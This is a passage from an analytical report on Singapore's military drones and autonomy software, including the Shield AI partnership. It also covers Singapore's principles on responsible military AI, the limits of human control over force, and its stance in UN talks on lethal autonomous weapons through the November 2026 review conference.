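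*Drones, 5G battlefield comms take centre stage at SAF's largest overseas drill* (Wong, 2026) reports that the 5th Battalion, Singapore Infantry Regiment, was to test its unmanned capabilities, including "attack-capable drones", at Exercise Wallaby in October 2026. The battalion was trying out ideas for the Next Generation Infantry Battalion, a new structure that gives infantry units a suite of drones. According to AsiaOne's *Soldiers will always be our most important asset* (2026), the purpose is to make units more effective while exposing soldiers to less danger.

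The exercise ended on 2 November, and the SAF does not seem to have published any results from the attack drones. It has also not said what weapon they carry, whether they used live warheads or, most importantly, how they attack. A soldier might steer the drone all the way to the target through its camera, or might mark the target on a screen and let the drone fly the last stretch by itself. In both cases a person chooses the target. A soldier who is steering can turn the drone away at the last second if the radio link holds, but a drone that flies the last stretch by itself might still attack if the link fails after the soldier has marked the target.

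The battalion's drone teams had theory lessons, simulator training and practice flights before they left for Australia, according to AsiaOne's *Exercise Wallaby 2026* (2026). Recruits get much less training, with a company of about 250 sharing 40 drones and each recruit getting about six hours, Wong reports. That is probably enough to learn the basics on a self-stabilising drone, but not to fly one in combat. Chan told Parliament that training would continue in Army units and leadership schools, and that the first reservist units would start operating drones from mid-2026.

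The Air Force's centre for unmanned warfare, one of the offices that Ng Eng Hen announced in 2025, now has a drone unit called DROID. The unit tried out small commercial drones at Forging Sabre (MINDEF).

More drones also need more radio capacity. At Wallaby 2026, DSTA and the SAF tested a flying 5G relay without the ground tether it had used a year earlier. It can hover up to 2 km from its base station and covers a radius of 400 metres (Wong, 2026, *SAF puts mobile anti-drone system and airborne 5G network to the test*). Each relay covers about half a square kilometre, so a widely spread force would need many of them.

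DSTA was more candid about the anti-drone system it tested alongside. The system detects drones from a moving pickup truck and forces them to land by jamming the link to their pilots. Ho Cheeng Tse, DSTA's technology development director, said soldiers had found that it sometimes failed to detect drones in time, and that terrain could make them hard to track consistently. Official accounts of Singapore's unmanned systems rarely include such detailed criticism.

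### What Shield AI supplies

Jamming is one reason to want aircraft that can keep operating without a pilot's commands. In March 2025 the Air Force and DSTA agreed to develop autonomous flight software with Shield AI (DSTA's *Tapping Technology and Partnerships to Navigate an Uncertain Tomorrow* (2025)). They expanded the partnership at the Singapore Airshow in February 2026.

Singapore's engineers use Shield AI's Hivemind software development kit, a package of ready-made code and tools for building their own programs. A kit like this typically supplies code for tasks every autonomous aircraft must do, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and staying out of forbidden airspace. The customer's engineers then typically write the mission itself, including where to search, in what order, what counts as a find and when to return. Shield AI has not published the exact division of work with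 Singapore. In its *Building Mission Autonomy for the Future of Singapore's Airpower*, Gregory Foo, an Air Force engineer, said the kit gave him "out of the box implementations" that he could use right away.

The company describes a search-and-rescue exercise in which an Ascent Spirit drone had to find an object in one of two zones separated by restricted airspace. After finding nothing in the first zone, the drone flew around the restricted airspace without a new command, found the object in the second zone and returned to base.

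The drone chose its actions based on what it found, so this test is a better example of autonomy than a flight along a pre-programmed route. People still set the goal and, presumably, the two zones. Shield AI is the only source for this account, and it has not said how many attempts the test took, how hard the object was to recognise or whether a person confirmed the find. One successful flight shows that the software can do the task, but not how reliably it does so.

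The wider claims have less support. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter (2026), the software can also avoid threats and respond to unexpected conditions, and helps operators complete missions "without human intervention". Of the claimed abilities, only rerouting clearly matches the published flight. "Without human intervention" is also vague about the operator's role, but most likely means that a person supervises and can step in without having to direct each step.

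That supervision depends on the radio link. Gosselin-Malo reports that Shield AI designed Hivemind to keep working when GPS or communications are poor. If the link fails completely, the supervising operator cannot stop the aircraft until the link returns. What the software may do in the meantime matters much more if the drone carries a weapon than if it is looking for a lost object. None of the published accounts describe Singapore using Hivemind on an armed aircraft.

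Shield AI says that Singapore plans to have crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together in 2026 and several aircraft cooperate by 2027. The 2027 date is slightly puzzling because DSTA's own module was already flying Spirit drones as a swarm in September 2025. Perhaps DSTA built the module without Hivemind, or perhaps the 2027 goal is more demanding and requires aircraft to reassign tasks among themselves as conditions change.

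### How independent the software makes Singapore

Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, said Singapore was heading towards "true sovereign autonomy", meaning it could create AI pilots and use them on its own aircraft and vehicles. He said only the United States can do that so far (Asia Pacific Defence Reporter). Shield AI goes further in its case study, claiming that Singapore already has a "fully self-reliant" development process. Both claims help the company sell its product to other governments. Ng Chad-Son, then DSTA's chief executive, was more careful, describing building the ability to develop and field such software independently as a priority and an important step forward.

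Singapore gains some independence because its engineers can write a new search pattern, test it and put it on a drone without waiting for a foreign company or telling it what the mission is. They also learn skills they could use on other software.

But the mission code still runs on top of Shield AI's code. If the route planner has a fault, Singapore's engineers can fix it themselves only if they have the source code and the right to change it, and neither side has said whether they do. Singapore may also depend on the company for licences, updates and support for new aircraft, and the American government could restrict exports. After a dispute, Singapore could probably keep using its current version for some time, but that version would gradually become outdated. According to the expansion announcement, feedback from Singapore led to refinements of the kit within six months. This suggests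 that Shield AI is a responsive supplier and that it probably made the changes itself.

Dependence on Hivemind could also grow, because each mission written for it makes switching more expensive. ST Engineering signed its own memorandum with Shield AI in February 2026 and sees possibilities for adding Hivemind to its system for controlling crewed and uncrewed machines together. If it does, two of the main organisations behind Singapore's unmanned systems would rely on the same American software.

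For the patrol boat, by contrast, DSO and DSTA wrote the navigation algorithm themselves, drawing on more than ten years of work. Buying a kit is much faster, but "sovereign" is probably too strong a word for the result. RC3 limits the risk somewhat, since DSTA owns the interface that soldiers use and could in principle connect it to aircraft running different autonomy software.

In March 2025, DSTA and the Air Force also agreed with a second American supplier, Anduril Industries, to explore autonomy for crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, aiming to give the Air Force a better picture of its surroundings. The partners do not appear to have announced any flights from this work.

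## What Singapore has said about human control

Singaporean officials have repeatedly said that people are responsible for what military AI does, but they have said much less about when a person must approve the use of force. Singapore's national principles do not require such approval, although the country has endorsed international declarations that mention human judgment and control.

### The four principles

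In October 2021 Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, announced "preliminary" principles for the defence establishment in his *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2021) at a technology summit. AI was to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe, but he did not define the words. The definitions are in the Government of Singapore's *Singapore’s National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, which it sent to the United Nations in 2025. Each principle addresses a particular risk:

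| Principle | Risk | What Singapore asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Emergent" behaviour, which the designers did not plan | Well-defined intended uses; developers and users are responsible for outcomes |
| Reliable | Errors or inaccurate output | Testing to a level that suits the intended use; as little unintended bias as possible; consistent output |
| Robust | Attackers who exploit the system | Design that anticipates cyber attacks and attempts to fool the AI; good records of the development process, so that people can explain what the system does |
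| Safe | Failure where safety is critical | Safety for the machine itself and for the equipment and personnel around it |

These are mostly engineering requirements, and DSTA does much of that work. In March 2025 Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, said the agency was working with companies and academics on ways to verify and validate AI-enabled autonomous systems, according to GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025).

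The wording is open to interpretation. Singapore has not specified what level of testing suits a weapon. Output can be consistent but wrong, as when software mistakes every bus for a truck. "Personnel" in the last row probably means the SAF's own people. Singapore covers civilians elsewhere in the submission, by committing to apply military AI in compliance with international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight.

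The principles also don't rule out a weapon that chooses its own targets. A designer could define a drone's intended use as finding and attacking armoured vehicles in a certain valley, test the drone thoroughly, protect it against hackers and name the people responsible for it. That drone would arguably satisfy all four principles even if no one approved each attack.

### Why responsibility is different from control

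Suppose a commander launches this drone and gives it an hour to search the valley. Forty minutes later, it attacks a farm tractor that its software has mistaken for an armoured vehicle. The commander is responsible under Singapore's first principle because she used the system and set the area and the time limit. But she did not choose the tractor and found out about it only after the attack, so being responsible did not give her the control she needed to prevent it.

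It can also be unfair to blame a person who has control, at least on paper. An officer might have to approve every attack but see only the words "armoured vehicle" on a screen. If the label is wrong and he had no way to check it, much of the fault lies with whoever built or fielded the system.

A commander who expects to answer for a drone's mistakes has good reason to control it closely, by limiting it to a small area and a short time or by insisting on confirming each target. But a commander under fire may decide the risk is worth taking, and the threat of punishment does little to prevent a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

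*Ethical problems posed by the use of autonomous weapon systems in war* (2021), an essay published by the Singapore Armed Forces, argues that accounting for what a fully autonomous weapon does is problematic, especially when it kills a non-combatant or a friendly soldier, but that semi-autonomous weapons don't have this problem. If that is right, Singapore can properly apply its first principle only to weapons that keep a person involved, so the principle would imply some human control after all. The essay is one author's opinion, though, and officials do not seem to have drawn this conclusion in public.

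Other governments' principles mention control more directly than Singapore's. Liivoja (2025) compared seven sets of principles in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, and separated the principles about human involvement from those about consequences. Britain's principles call for "clearly defined means" of exercising human control throughout a system's life. Under the American and NATO principles, people should exercise appropriate judgment and care. Liivoja classed Singapore's wording as being about consequences. The United States and NATO also want AI to be "governable", which broadly means that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Neither Singapore nor Britain has an equivalent principle.

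The difference may be smaller in practice than it looks. Liivoja doubted that phrases such as "appropriate levels of judgment" clarify what a person has to do, and suspected that no general formula could, because the control needed depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Humanitarian law also indirectly requires a good deal of control. Attackers must aim only at lawful targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, all of which are hard to do with a weapon they can't predict. Singapore has committed itself to that law and so has accepted some need for control, but it has not accepted a rule that a person must approve each attack.

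### Statements that come closer to control

Singapore has gone further when endorsing international documents. In September 2024 it co-hosted the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul, where more than 60 countries endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint covers human involvement, judgment and control, and its endorsers agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, as Liivoja noted.

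Ng said the Blueprint would help militaries use AI responsibly, "ensuring appropriate human decision making at crisis points" (Singapore's Ministry of Defence, *Dr Ng*, 2024). This is probably the closest that a Singaporean defence minister has come to calling for human control over force. But he did not define "crisis points", which could mean every strike or only decisions such as whether to retaliate against another country. At a roundtable at the same summit, Ng described the Blueprint in terms of safeguards, responsibility and compliance with international law, and said it was "aligned" with Singapore's own approach (Ng, *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2024). He did not mention human control there.

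In 2023 Singapore had endorsed both REAIM's earlier Call to Action and the American-led Political Declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. The Political Declaration includes human oversight and a responsible human chain of command. Singapore accepted these ideas in a non-binding international statement but did not add them to its own four principles when it restated those principles in 2025. In a more modest regional statement in February 2025, Southeast Asian defence ministers promised to promote accountable and responsible use of AI and to share information about it.

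Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, was blunter at the UN Security Council in September 2025. He said that in current wars "human fingers, even today, are often not on the triggers", because armies must urgently identify and deal with many targets (*Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2025)). He added that "we" had outsourced the job to AI systems, presumably meaning the countries fighting those wars rather than Singapore.

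Balakrishnan was also worried about governments handing strategic decisions to AI. He argued that deterrence has worked because each side assumed it was dealing with human beings, who have inhibitions and instinctively value life. If AI makes those decisions, that assumption fails, and in the worst case nuclear deterrence might fail too. He called for guardrails and gave Singapore's four principles as the national example, though none of them would require a human to fire a weapon.

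Singapore's language about technology has also changed. In 2021 Ng called it axiomatic that technology is neutral, since "humans start wars, not technologies". By July 2026, Singapore was warning at a digital defence symposium that technology was becoming an "actor in its own right" (CNA, *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'*, 2026). The warning suggests that officials take loss of control more seriously than before, but it doesn't specify which decisions people must make.

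### Who authorises fire

Neither DSTA nor the SAF appears to have published a general rule on who may authorise an unmanned system to fire. MINDEF has said that people remotely operate the equipment on the Navy's patrol boat, but this describes how one vessel works now and does not commit the Navy to the same arrangement on the next one.

This silence is not evidence that machines make the decision, because armed forces usually keep their detailed rules for opening fire secret so that an enemy can't exploit them. A general policy would reveal much less. Britain has published the directive that puts its AI principles into practice, which requires staff to identify everyone an AI system could affect, including the targets of an attack, and to assess the effect on each group (Liivoja). Singapore does not seem to have published anything comparable, so outsiders can't tell how DSTA's engineers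 turn "responsible" into a design requirement.

### Singapore's position on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Singapore became a party in 2024, according to *Statement by Ariel Koh, Delegate to the 80th UN General Assembly* (2025). Some writers give 2023, probably because the convention takes effect for a country six months after it joins.

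A group of governmental experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement. In May 2025 its working definition covered weapons that "can select and engage a target, without intervention by a human user", as quoted in *Southeast Asia Can’t Afford to Sit Out the “Killer Robots” Debate* (Liu, 2025). The Navy's patrol boat falls outside this definition as long as people choose its targets and fire its gun, even if it steers itself. Some older weapons might fall inside it, such as ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, so the definition affects what countries could keep as well as what they could build. In October 2025 states still disagreed about the definition and about how to ensure human control, according to *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025).

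Singapore supports a two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, and accept limits on the rest so that armed forces use them lawfully. Using a weapon of the first kind would already break the law, so how much the approach would change depends largely on the limits. Pakistan, for example, has proposed restricting how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it attacks. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) does not record Singapore as proposing specific limits, calling for a binding treaty or supporting a standard of human control. Of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states, 35 clearly supported a treaty and 36 supported such a standard.

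Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out the current official position in *Disarmament*. The ministry considers the expert group the most appropriate forum and hopes that states "will achieve alignment on the elements of an instrument". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration with no legal force, so this wording does not commit Singapore to either.

Singapore has been similarly cautious in the talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to move towards negotiations. Singapore instead joined Australia, Britain, Canada and others in a statement about considering the next steps. This doesn't prove that Singapore opposes a treaty. As Liu pointed out, the Philippines wants one and did not join Brazil's statement either, perhaps because of its wording or because diplomats had too little time to consult their capital.

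Singapore was among the more active speakers at the March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria has praised Singapore for bringing practical examples to the discussion.

Singapore has plausible reasons for its caution. A small state depends on international rules, as Singapore told the UN in its submission. But a treaty that the largest military powers refuse to join would bind Singapore and not them, and Singapore is short of soldiers. Officials have not said that this is why they are cautious.

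### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow. By September, 76 states, including 70 of the parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. That was a majority of the parties, but the convention works by consensus.

After five days of talks that ran into overtime, the parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). Opposition from arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel led to a deal that leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding (CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming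 to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). Campaigners called the deal watered down.

The outcome is close to what Singapore asked for. Work continues in the forum it prefers, and Thoni expects it to sort weapons into those that humanitarian law forbids and those that states can regulate, much like Singapore's two tiers. The decision needed consensus, so Singapore at least did not block it.

Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Whether Singapore was one of them is unconfirmed, and its published position does not commit it to a binding treaty.

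Singapore's votes in the UN General Assembly are also unconfirmed. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject won 152 votes in 2023, and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The next two received 156 and 163 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Even a yes vote from Singapore would reveal little about its view of a treaty, since Australia voted for the 2024 resolution but did not support negotiating a binding treaty.

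### Software that recommends targets

An agreement on LAWS could leave out the kind of AI that the SAF has demonstrated most openly. In a 2024 commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Mei Ching Liu argued that the focus on "killer robots" has drawn attention away from decision-support systems. These combine data such as drone footage and phone records, then recommend what to strike, when and how. A person still makes the decision, so the software is not an autonomous weapon, however much that person relies on it. The program that produced "actionable targets" for the SAF's strike demonstration in April 2026 seems to be such a system.

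Liu's main example was Lavender, a system that Israel allegedly used in Gaza to estimate the likelihood that a person belonged to an armed group. Critics alleged that its operators rubber-stamped the results, which would mean that having a human in the loop made little difference.

Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from outside. If the software is right 95% of the time, an officer who approves everything will also be right 95% of the time and may look competent. The useful figure is the share of wrong recommendations the officer rejects, and only requiring human approval would not measure it.

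Singapore's four principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover decision-support software, but they don't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. Liu advised Singapore to use its standing in international talks to get this software more attention. Singapore has supported broader discussions of military AI. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) welcomed a Dutch and South Korean resolution on the subject, and in its 2025 submission Singapore said it was open to a UN working group on military AI as a whole. Such a group could discuss targeting software, though Singapore did not single it out.

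Singapore argues that AI can improve precision and commanders' situational awareness, and so reduce harm to civilians. Some of the experts Liu cited make a similar argument for decision-support systems, which can help a commander compare weapons and estimate the damage each would do. This is plausible, especially if the decision would otherwise fall to a tired officer with a poor map. But precision helps only if the target is right, and faster targeting may lead to more strikes. If AI halved the civilian harm from each strike but armies carried out three times as many, total harm would rise by half. Singapore also acknowledges that AI without proper governance could lead to escalation and miscalculation. It has not published evidence from its own systems to support either argument.
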